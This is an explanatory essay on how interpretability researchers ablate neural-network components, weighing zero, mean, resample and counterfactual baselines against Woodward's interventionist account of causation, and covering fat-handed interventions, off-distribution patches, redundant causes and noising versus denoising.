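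Woodward's 1997 version leads to a more sensible verdict. It states those conditions for a change to a single unit, such as one plant, and prohibits a correlation between I and the other causes of Y. Fixing the input also fixes the other causes, except those that change because of X, so I has nothing to be correlated with. Each comparison then properly measures an effect for one input. The average over prompts is an average of these proper measurements, though the second setting of X may differ between prompts.

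The same reasoning applies to the per-template means that Wang and colleagues used in the IOI study. The template determines which mean replaces the activation, and it also affects the output in other ways. M3 therefore fails across templates but holds within a single prompt.

Choosing the two inputs independently removes the problem. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. In the interchange intervention it defines, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input, records some of its activations, and fixes the same activations to those values in a run on a "base" input. The definition doesn't require the source to depend on the base. In one of the paper's examples, an input consists of four shapes, each of one of three kinds, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 base-source pairs. If a researcher tries all the pairs,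 or picks pairs at random, the replacement value is independent of the base input, so M3 holds across the whole set.

That procedure amounts to resample ablation. The researcher loses the advantage of choosing the partner input, which is knowing how the two inputs differ.

### Does zero ablation fail because of normalisation?

Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, part of an online collection of tests for interpretability research, uses Woodward's criteria to rank ablation methods. It places zero ablation below mean ablation, and both below resampling and calibrated noise. It objects that an activation of exactly zero is unnatural and may trigger nonlinear reactions in later parts of the network, such as normalisation layers and softmax. It calls these reactions a "confounding path".

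A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a later component uses it. Softmax converts a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. In both cases, changing one input also changes the outputs for the others.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the stream has two entries. Component A writes 3 to one, component B writes 4 to the other, and the output is B's entry after normalisation. Normalisation divides each entry by the stream's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the output is 4/5 = 0.8. Ablating A by setting it to zero reduces the length to 4 and raises the output to 4/4 = 1, although A never writes to B's entry and B still writes 4.

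The instruction changes A, A changes the length of the stream, and the length changes the output. This isn't confounding in Woodward's sense, because a confounding path would have to reach the output without going through A. M4 explicitly allows changes to variables on a path through A. The normalisation layer behaves differently only because A has a different value, whereas a placebo effect would occur even if the pill contained no drug.

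The path also exists without an intervention. If A writes 3 on some inputs and 1 on others, the stream's length varies, and so does B's entry. Rescaling B's contribution is part of what A does in this network, so a measure that left it out would be incomplete. Mean ablation also acts through this path. If A's average is 2, mean ablation changes the length to about 4.47 and the output to about 0.89. So if the path disqualified zero ablation, it would disqualify mean ablation too.

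The objection gets no support from the clause in the 1997 version that forbids the intervention from changing the causal relationships between Y and its other causes. In the example, B's 4 counts for 0.8 before the ablation and 1 after it, but the formula that determines the output stays the same. It always divided B's entry by the length of the stream, and that length always depended partly on A. Similarly, removing the oxygen from a room changes what happens when someone strikes a match, but it doesn't change the chemistry of combustion. Editing the normalisation layer itself would violate the clause.

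Mechanistic Validity's preferred alternatives don't meet Woodward's conditions any better. Its noise method adds noise between half and four times the standard deviation of the component's activation. This is the only method in the table above that fails M1, so a ranking by the four conditions would put it last. Mechanistic Validity also treats the mean as a natural value, though a component may never produce its own average. Its remaining argument is that a causal relationship should be stable across many replacement values. This requirement applies to the relationship, not the intervention, so it can't show that any single ablation is improper.

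The worry behind the objection is still reasonable. García-Carrasco and colleagues call zero ablation "aggressive" because zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task could send later, relevant components off-distribution. In their pruning experiments, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero ablation. On Woodward's definition, a component whose removal changes the output is a cause of the output, so "irrelevant" must mean something narrower, such as that the component's ordinary variation doesn't matter for the task. Someone who wants to know about ordinary variation has good reason to avoid zero, but zero ablation is still a proper intervention. Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model, but M1 to M4 give no reason to expect any other value to be neutral either.

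### Must the replacement value be possible?

Woodward's definition refers to possible interventions, which might seem to exclude some baselines, such as 0 for a neuron whose activation never falls below 2 on any input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two ways of thinking about interventions. In a setting intervention, we suppose that X has a certain value and work out what follows, with no limits on when we may do so. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be possible in some substantial sense. Woodward sees advantages in this constraint but interprets it generously. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might disturb the tides directly and so violate M2. Woodward still considers the constraint met, because Newton's theory determines what the tides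 would do if only the moon's pull were different.

Physicists reason in a similar way about a force that acts for a single instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* explain that no real process could deliver such a force, but the mathematics is well behaved and the predictions are sensible. The constraint does exclude changes that nobody can describe coherently, such as turning a raven into a lizard while it remains the same animal.

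Every baseline passes this test, because the researcher performs the overwrite and the computer calculates the result. The value doesn't have to be one that some input would produce, since Woodward's account allows even physically impossible interventions.

For neural networks, the choice between the two conceptions hardly matters. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger argues that Woodward could drop both M1 to M4 and the possibility requirement, and instead imagine that a small miracle sets X to a new value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward doubts that this simpler account would give all the same causal judgments, for example on whether being a raven causes a bird to be black. Luke Glynn makes a similar proposal, and Woodward objects that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracles.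 Direction is also a problem, because an equation that relates the moon's pull to the tides can be solved either way. One could "set" the tides and calculate a different pull, although the tides don't cause the moon's gravity. None of these difficulties arises in a network. The experimenter can overwrite any activation and already has the causal graph, and the computation has a direction, so overwriting a late activation leaves earlier ones unchanged. An overwrite is also about as close to a miracle as an experimenter can get, because the activation changes while everything that normally produces it stays the same.

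A stricter rule would allow only values that the component takes on some input. Resample and counterfactual ablation would always pass, but zero, mean and optimal ablation would pass only if their constants were among those values. *Causal Abstraction* adopts a rule of this kind for interchange interventions, to compare a network with a simpler algorithm. Suppose one step of the algorithm decides whether two shapes are the same. Running the network on pairs of shapes shows which activations go with "same" and which with "different". An activation that no input produces, such as the average of a "same" activation and a "different" one, has no counterpart in the algorithm, so its effect can't be compared with the effect of any value in the algorithm.

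The rule is sensible for that purpose, but it isn't a condition on causation. The average activation still affects the output, and the researcher can calculate that effect exactly. But the average has no interpretation as "same" or "different". Researchers often want such an interpretation because they are studying a high-level variable, such as the name the network is tracking, rather than the activation itself. An overwrite may be a poor intervention on the name even if it is a perfect intervention on the activation.

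## When does an ablation change more than the variable under study?

Researchers who overwrite an activation usually want to draw a conclusion about something it represents, such as the name the network is tracking. Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention always concern a particular X and Y, so an overwrite that meets them for the activation may not meet them for the name.

### Fat hands and ambiguous manipulations

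An intervention on X is fat-handed if it also changes some other cause of Y by a route that doesn't pass through X. For example, a gardener who applies fertiliser dissolved in water also gives the plants extra water, which helps them grow. Giving the untreated plants the same amount of water fixes this.

A different problem arises when X can change in more than one way. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

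| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

In the imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% get heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower that figure to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on whether HDL or LDL goes up. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. An honest answer about its effect would be the whole range, or "can't tell". A randomised trial would give a single number, which would be misleading. If the trial used one drug, its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease.

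The ambiguity doesn't always matter. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease at medium total cholesterol is 0.3 whether HDL or LDL is high. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, but the effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some statisticians and epidemiologists consider causal claims unclear when the manipulation has several possible interpretations with different results. One response is to replace such a claim with one about a variable that has a well-defined manipulation, such as LDL.

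Ablation can be ambiguous in the same way. In the sports example from Miller and colleagues, mean ablation and counterfactual ablation of the whole model both remove the information about which sport an athlete plays, but accuracy falls to chance under mean ablation and to zero under counterfactual ablation.

### Can anyone intervene on a variable that other variables realise?

Philosophers say that one variable supervenes on others if it can't change unless at least one of them does. For example, total cholesterol supervenes on LDL and HDL, and the name a network is tracking supervenes on the network's activations.

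The philosopher Michael Baumgartner has argued that Woodward's original account has problems with such variables. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter prove a version of the claim for mechanisms and their parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of potassium ions escaping from certain cells, the water pressure in those cells dropping and the tissue collapsing.

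Suppose someone uses a touch to change the folding and see what happens in the cells. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes, so the touch must also affect the cells. Most philosophers who study mechanisms hold that a whole does not cause changes in its own parts, and that the parts do not cause changes in the whole. If so, the touch must affect the cells by a route that doesn't go through the folding, which Woodward's conditions forbid. Every other cause of the folding has the same problem, so no ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the cells is possible.

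The same reasoning applies to a tracked name and the network's output. Any overwrite that changes the name also changes the activations that realise it. Those activations affect the output, and the overwrite doesn't change them by changing the name. Under the original conditions, every intervention on a high-level variable would therefore be fat-handed, and no claim about what such a variable causes could pass the test.

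In 2011, Woodward amended the conditions so that the intervention may affect Y through the variables on which X supervenes, and the experimenter no longer has to hold those variables fixed. This is sensible for networks, because an experimenter can't change which name a network represents without changing some of its activations.

Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the amendment makes a whole count as a cause of its parts. The touch is now a legitimate intervention on the folding, and the cells change, so by Woodward's definition the folding causes the changes in the cells. (The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other.) Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to add a requirement that at least one possible intervention changes the cause strictly before the effect changes. A whole and its parts change together, so neither counts as a cause of the other. A network's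 output comes after its activations, so a tracked name can still count as a cause of the output under this requirement.

Woodward's exemption covers the activations that realise the variable under study, but not a second high-level variable that affects the output and changes at the same time. If the same activation carries both the name and its position in the sentence, an overwrite that changes both is still fat-handed with respect to the name.

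### A direction that carries two features

Suppose a component's activation along one direction depends on two features of a sentence's subject. It starts at 10, then changes by +3 if the subject is plural or −3 if it is singular, and by +1 if the subject is a person or −1 if it is a thing. The network adds this activation to the score for the word "they". If four subjects are equally common, the activation is 14 for "senators", 12 for "tables", 8 for "senator" and 6 for "table".

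The current prompt is about senators, and a researcher wants to know how much the subject's number contributes to the score.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in score | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −14 | both features and the constant 10 |
| Mean over all subjects | 10 | −4 | both features |
| Random subject | 14, 12, 8 or 6 | −4 on average | both features, depending on the draw |
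| Mean over people only | 11 | −3 | number |
| Partner "senator" | 8 | −6 | number |
| Partner "table" | 6 | −8 | both features |

Every row is a surgical overwrite of the activation and correctly measures the effect on the score, but only the mean over people and the partner "senator" isolate the effect of grammatical number. Their results differ because the partner's −6 compares a plural subject with a singular one, while the mean's −3 compares it with the average of the two. Optimal ablation doesn't isolate number here either. If the loss is the squared error in the score, the best constant is 10, the same as the overall mean.

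To isolate number, a baseline has to preserve the fact that the subject is a person, so the replacement value must depend on the current prompt. Total ablation of a component that carries two relevant features therefore can't leave one of them intact across prompts. Li and Janson insist on total ablation, which suits a question about everything the component contributes but not a question about one feature.

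Published partner prompts sometimes change two features. CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, has number-agreement tasks that pair "senators" with "minister", which changes both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, built new pairs from the same sentences, some changing only the number and others only the noun. Changing only the noun moved the output by an average of 0.00 times the full effect, so the extra difference was probably harmless in these tasks. Even the number-only pairs can't separate the effect of the subject's number from that of some other property of the plural word form.

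### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

When two features lie along different directions, a researcher can overwrite one without changing the other, but this can create a combination of values that the network never produces on its own.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall inside a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one run gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from one run with the second neuron's value from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

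√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

The point lies outside the circle, even though each neuron's value is one it takes on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues prove more generally that patching is certain to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If the set is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

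Resample ablation replaces activations with values the model actually produces, but mixing those values with the current prompt's activations can create a combination the model never produces. In the ring example from *Causal scrubbing*, resampling the whole activation always gives a point on the ring, but resampling only one of its two coordinates can give a point off it. The same can happen when resampling a whole head, since its output from another prompt may never occur alongside the other heads' outputs on the current prompt.

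Grant and colleagues also measured how far the altered activations diverge from natural ones under three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two classes' average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks an activation down into features, replaces the activation with its own reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to copy from another run so that the output changes as a simple algorithm predicts.

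The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter model. All three measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points of one set must move to match another set. Each method produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this shows only that divergence is common, not that the methods are invalid.

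### When divergence does harm

Some divergence from natural activations has no effect on the output. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to h doesn't change what the layer passes on. If later steps depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 50 doesn't change the output, even if 50 never occurs naturally alongside the other activations.

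In other cases, divergence activates a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units. Each outputs zero when its total input is negative, and the network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. Two natural inputs belong to A and two to B. The researcher adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation to each B activation. The last row gives the result for the average of the two A activations.

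| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference makes the network classify both B inputs as A. The first B changes class only because of unit 3, which no natural input activates, so this change is misleading evidence that the network distinguishes A from B along this direction. The second B changes class through unit 1, which a natural A also uses, so the evidence from it is less clearly misleading.

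Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered activation to the nearest point in the region between natural activations of the intended class. For both altered inputs here, that point is the average of the two A activations. Its sum is 0, so neither B changes class any more, and they conclude that the original effect came from the divergence. However, the average is not a natural activation either, and the network doesn't classify it as A even though it lies halfway between two activations that it does classify as A. Mean ablation can fail for the same reason.

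An ablation can also mislead when it combines ordinary values from different runs. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ equals h₂ in every normal run, so the two cancel. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give an output of 1. Copying the second value from a run with activations (3, 3, −1, −1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The sign flips, as it would if the whole input had changed, even though the network normally gets its answer from h₃ and h₄. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in trained models.

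A test in one context may also miss harm that appears in another. In an extended version of the hidden-unit example, the altered activation gives class A until a context variable reaches 0.75, and then gives class C. Without the alteration, C appears only when that variable reaches 1. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues emphasise. Adding v with Wv = 0 can't mislead anyone about what the layer computes as a whole, but it can mislead someone studying individual weights, because it changes the separate products of weights and activations, even though those changes add up to zero. A researcher who wants to check that v has no effect needs to add it. In the example with three hidden units, the overwrite is a proper intervention on the activation, and the activation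 does cause the class to change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally identifies A that way. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful to which claims.

Grant and colleagues have some evidence that divergence matters. They trained small networks on an artificial task with ten classes and fitted DAS to one group of classes. The more the altered activations diverged during training, the less accurate DAS was on the other classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding a penalty during training reduced the divergence, but they warn that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways.

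### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already debated whether patching can misrepresent a network by activating a pathway it doesn't normally use. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", using a tiny network that Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examine. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected, since the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, since the output depends on it but the input never changes it. Only the third carries x to the output.

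With x = 1 the state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x = 3 the state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher patches the x = 1 run by copying in only the part of the x = 3 state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0) itself. The patched state is therefore (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for x = 3, but the patch leaves the third number at 1 and produces the change entirely through the dormant second number.

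Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the IOI task. Patching a learned direction in one MLP block lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block raised it by 8%. They attributed the effect to a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation in 2024, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

In the toy network, changing the second number changes the output, so the number is a cause of the output on Woodward's definition, and an engineer could use it to steer the network. But x never affects the output through that number. The patch is therefore evidence about what can control the output, but is misleading about how the network computes that output. Grant and colleagues add that a dormant part, by definition, does not vary across inputs, so any change to it takes the network outside its natural range.

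### When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz began with a puzzle in published results. Copying one learned direction from another run often changes the output more than copying the entire state at the same place, even though the state includes that direction. Researchers usually take a larger effect as better evidence that they have found the concept.

If a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the changes in the output sum, to a first-order approximation, to the change from patching the whole state at once. So patching one part can change the output more than patching the whole state only if the remaining parts change it in the opposite direction. Suppose that changing the input moves the state by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state then changes the output by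 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and changes the output by 1.207. The remaining part, (0.146, −0.354), changes the output by −0.207. The extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate, which the change in input didn't move.

Training with an objective that rewards larger effects tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models, at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. With cross-entropy, the usual objective, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they started from the same initial directions but trained DAS to match the whole-state effect, the median result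 was within 3.0% of it.

Earlier in the network, patching the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. At the verb of a film review, for example, copying the whole state at layer 10 of a small Qwen model had 0.09 times the effect of changing the input, while copying only the learned direction had 0.86 times the effect. Much of the excess arose because patching the learned direction changed how strongly later positions attended to the patched place. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess.

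Using real activations as the baseline doesn't prevent the inflation, because every value in these comparisons comes from a real second run and the only difference is how much of the state the researcher copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect alongside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. This catches inflated effects, but not every misleading one. In the network with the dormant number, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Nor does a larger effect than the whole state's prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues judged one direction in the residual stream faithful to the network's computation, although it lowered the IOI logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

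### An overwrite that misses its target

An ablation can also be fat-handed because it removes part of a component other than its target. In GPT-2, each attention block puts its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. Suppose there are two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 2), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

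Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and tested its consequences in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a repeated sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured after the projection had almost no correlation with those measured before it (r = 0.057), and the two sets of measurements had none of their top five heads in common. In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

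Huang ran only zero ablation, but no other baseline would fix the error, because a mean or resampled value written in the wrong place would still alter every head's contribution. The test from the last section, overwriting a component with its own activation, would not detect the error, because it changes nothing wherever the overwrite happens. Huang's code instead checks that the overwrite zeroes the chosen head's part of the projection's input and leaves the other heads' parts unchanged.

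### Matching the baseline to the claim

If a researcher claims only that a component affects the output, fat-handedness gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, as long as the ablation overwrites only that component. The choice of baseline matters more for claims about features and about how the network ordinarily operates.

| Claim | Baselines that lower the risk | What can still go wrong |
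|---|---|---|
| One feature carried by the component affects the output | A partner that differs only in that feature, or a mean or random draw over inputs that match the current one in other relevant features | The partner or reference set may differ in a feature nobody considered |
| The network uses the component in this way on ordinary inputs | The component's whole activation from a real run | The activation may not fit with the rest of the current run |

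An ablation can change features other than the one under study, and it can give the component a value it never normally takes. Zero ablation does both when zero is far from the component's usual values. Mean and optimal ablation remove every varying feature at once and may also use a value the component never takes. Resample ablation uses a value the component does take, but it usually still changes other features. Adding noise to the embeddings also disturbs many features at once, and the results may not resemble any ordinary input.

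Counterfactual ablation is best for a claim about one feature if a suitable partner exists. To find one, the researcher needs some idea of what else the component carries, which is often what they are trying to learn. A set of partners that each change a different suspected feature can help, as the noun-only pairs did for number agreement.

Copying more of the network's state from the partner's run reduces the risk of unusual combinations. If a researcher copies every position of a whole layer between two aligned prompts of the same length, the network gives exactly the partner's output. This creates no unnatural state, but it doesn't show which component in the layer was responsible. A narrower overwrite can show that, but it mixes the two runs. Choosing a partner that differs in only one feature reduces the mixing but doesn't eliminate it. If several components encode whether the subject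 is singular or plural and the researcher overwrites only one, the network then encodes the subject as singular in one place and plural elsewhere, which may never happen on an ordinary sentence.

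## Does the effect depend on what the rest of the network is doing?

If several components carry the same information, overwriting one of them may change nothing, however carefully the researcher chooses the replacement value. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, Y = max(A, B), and both are 1 on the current input. Replacing A with a baseline of 0 leaves Y at 1 because B is still 1.

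| A | B | Y = max(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A in the intact network doesn't change Y, because B keeps Y at 1. But if both components are off, switching A back on raises Y from 0 to 1. Both experiments compare the same two values of A, and only the value of B differs. The effect of A therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network as well as on which two values of A are compared.

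If the output were A + B, the background wouldn't matter, since A would add 1 whatever B was. The background matters when contributions don't add up, which is often the case in a transformer because normalisation, softmax and the MLP blocks are nonlinear.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Most ablation studies use a counterfactual test, which counts a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test systematically misses redundant causes. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller thinks it is rare in everyday life but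 a real concern in neural networks, which are so redundant that engineers can prune them without losing much performance. If either of two neurons is enough to push a later neuron close to its maximum, ablating only one of them makes little difference, so a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time will miss both.

In preemption, a related pattern, one cause stops the other from acting. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Mueller gives two examples from real networks. Some backup heads in the IOI circuit matter much more once researchers ablate the name movers, and in the Hydra effect, later layers partly make up for an ablated one. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see whether others start to matter. Overdetermination gives no such starting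 point, so the researcher may have to test combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples.

A redundant component might have a small effect rather than none, since effects in a network are matters of degree. Mueller argues that researchers can still miss such a component, because they usually keep only those whose effect exceeds some threshold. But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that do the same job usually add up, so each has a measurable share. The max example is therefore an extreme case, and how close real networks come to it is an empirical question.

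### Dependence is not transitive

Counterfactual tests also give surprising results for chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) uses this example from the philosopher Ned Hall to argue that A can cause B and B can cause Y without A causing Y.

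Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, let B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and let Y be 1 if the hiker survives. The hiker ducks exactly when there is a boulder, so B = A, and

Y = 1 − A(1 − B).

While the boulder is coming (A = 1), changing B from ducking (1) to not ducking (0) lowers Y to 0. Taking away the boulder by changing A to 0 also changes B to 0, but Y remains 1 because ducking only makes a difference while a boulder is coming.

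The same structure can occur in a network, where an early head strongly affects a later neuron and that neuron strongly affects the output, but ablating the head leaves the output unchanged. Mueller cites conditions that rule this out. The early component must be able to produce every value of the later one, and the later one must lie on every path from the early component to the output. Single heads and neurons are unlikely to meet these conditions, because many paths run in parallel. The whole residual stream can lie on every path, but it carries too much information to be easy to interpret.

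A researcher who keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can therefore miss the ones that build an intermediate feature. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that feeds into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's prediction, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences.

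### Holding other components fixed

Interventionists have a reply to the problem of redundant causes. A total cause in Woodward's sense only has to make a difference to its effect for some values of the other variables. A makes a difference to Y when B = 0, so A is a cause of Y.

This shows that A can affect Y, but not that A being 1 helped make Y equal 1 on this particular run. Philosophers call the latter a question of actual causation. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Guenther, 2022) describes a common test for it, which is whether the effect depends on the cause under some supposition about the other variables. The difficulty is deciding which suppositions to allow.

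Hitchcock's approach works well for preemption. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses their nerve. Without the trainee's shot, the victim would still have died. But if neither the trainee nor the supervisor had fired, the victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot counts as a cause. The corresponding experiment on a network is to ablate a name mover head while freezing the backup heads at their activations from the undisturbed run.

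Freezing B doesn't help in the max example, because B is actually 1, and freezing it there keeps Y at 1. We can only see A's contribution by setting B to a value it doesn't have on this run. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same equation using a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. The two older versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, allow us to suppose that nobody dropped the match, so the lightning counts as a cause, and likewise the match. The modified version only allows us to freeze variables at their actual values, so the lightning and the match together count as the cause, and each is part of it.

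Both policies have drawbacks. If we may suppose values that didn't occur, some factors that did nothing count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. In another example, one candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate joins the ballot and gets no votes, the older versions count the two votes for the loser as causes of the victory. In a network, a head that would suppress a certain wrong answer could count as a cause of the right one, even on a prompt where nothing promoted the wrong one.

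If we may freeze variables only at their actual values, the verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. For example, if we add variables that record whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, then the lightning and the match each count as a full cause, even under the modified version. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* instead develops a theory whose verdicts don't change when inessential variables are removed. The choice of variables matters in practice for networks, because researchers decide whether to use layers, heads or neurons. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified version, partly because it avoids spurious causes.

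Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. In the max example, the four rows of the table contain every fact about how Y depends on A and B. The definitions differ in which rows they compare. Interventionists can therefore say that A is a cause, but they can't treat "the effect of ablating A" as a single number.

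### Noising and denoising

Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by ablating them when they are active and activating them when they are not. Researchers who work with pairs of prompts call these procedures noising and denoising, though neither has to involve random noise. In noising, they run the network on the original prompt and copy in a component's activation from the partner prompt, which is counterfactual ablation. In denoising, they run the network on the partner prompt and copy in the component's activation from the original.

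Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two results are related. Let x be the original prompt and p its partner. Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect,

NIE = M(x) − M(x; do(A = A(p))),

and denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

PIE = M(p; do(A = A(x))) − M(p).

The difference between them is the interaction,

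INT = M(x) − M(p; do(A = A(x))) − M(x; do(A = A(p))) + M(p),

so NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when everything else switches from its state on p to its state on x.

In the max example, suppose that A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the partner. The NIE is 1 − 1 = 0, the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the equation becomes 0 = 1 − 1. If Y is instead the smaller of A and B, so that the output needs both components, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0, and the interaction is 1.

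| Output | NIE: remove A from the intact run | PIE: restore A when both are off | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even with a suitable partner prompt, a researcher who uses only noising will miss A when either component is enough, and one who uses only denoising will miss it when both are necessary.

The word "pure" comes from the statistics of indirect effects, where it means that the interaction term is excluded. The PIE still has a background, which is the network's state on the partner prompt. If the researcher swapped the labels "original" and "partner", the two quantities would swap too, apart from their signs.

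### Close and distant contrasts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let δ_A be the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. Let K be the greatest curvature of the output in the region between the four runs, where curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

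|INT| ≤ ‖δ_A‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K.

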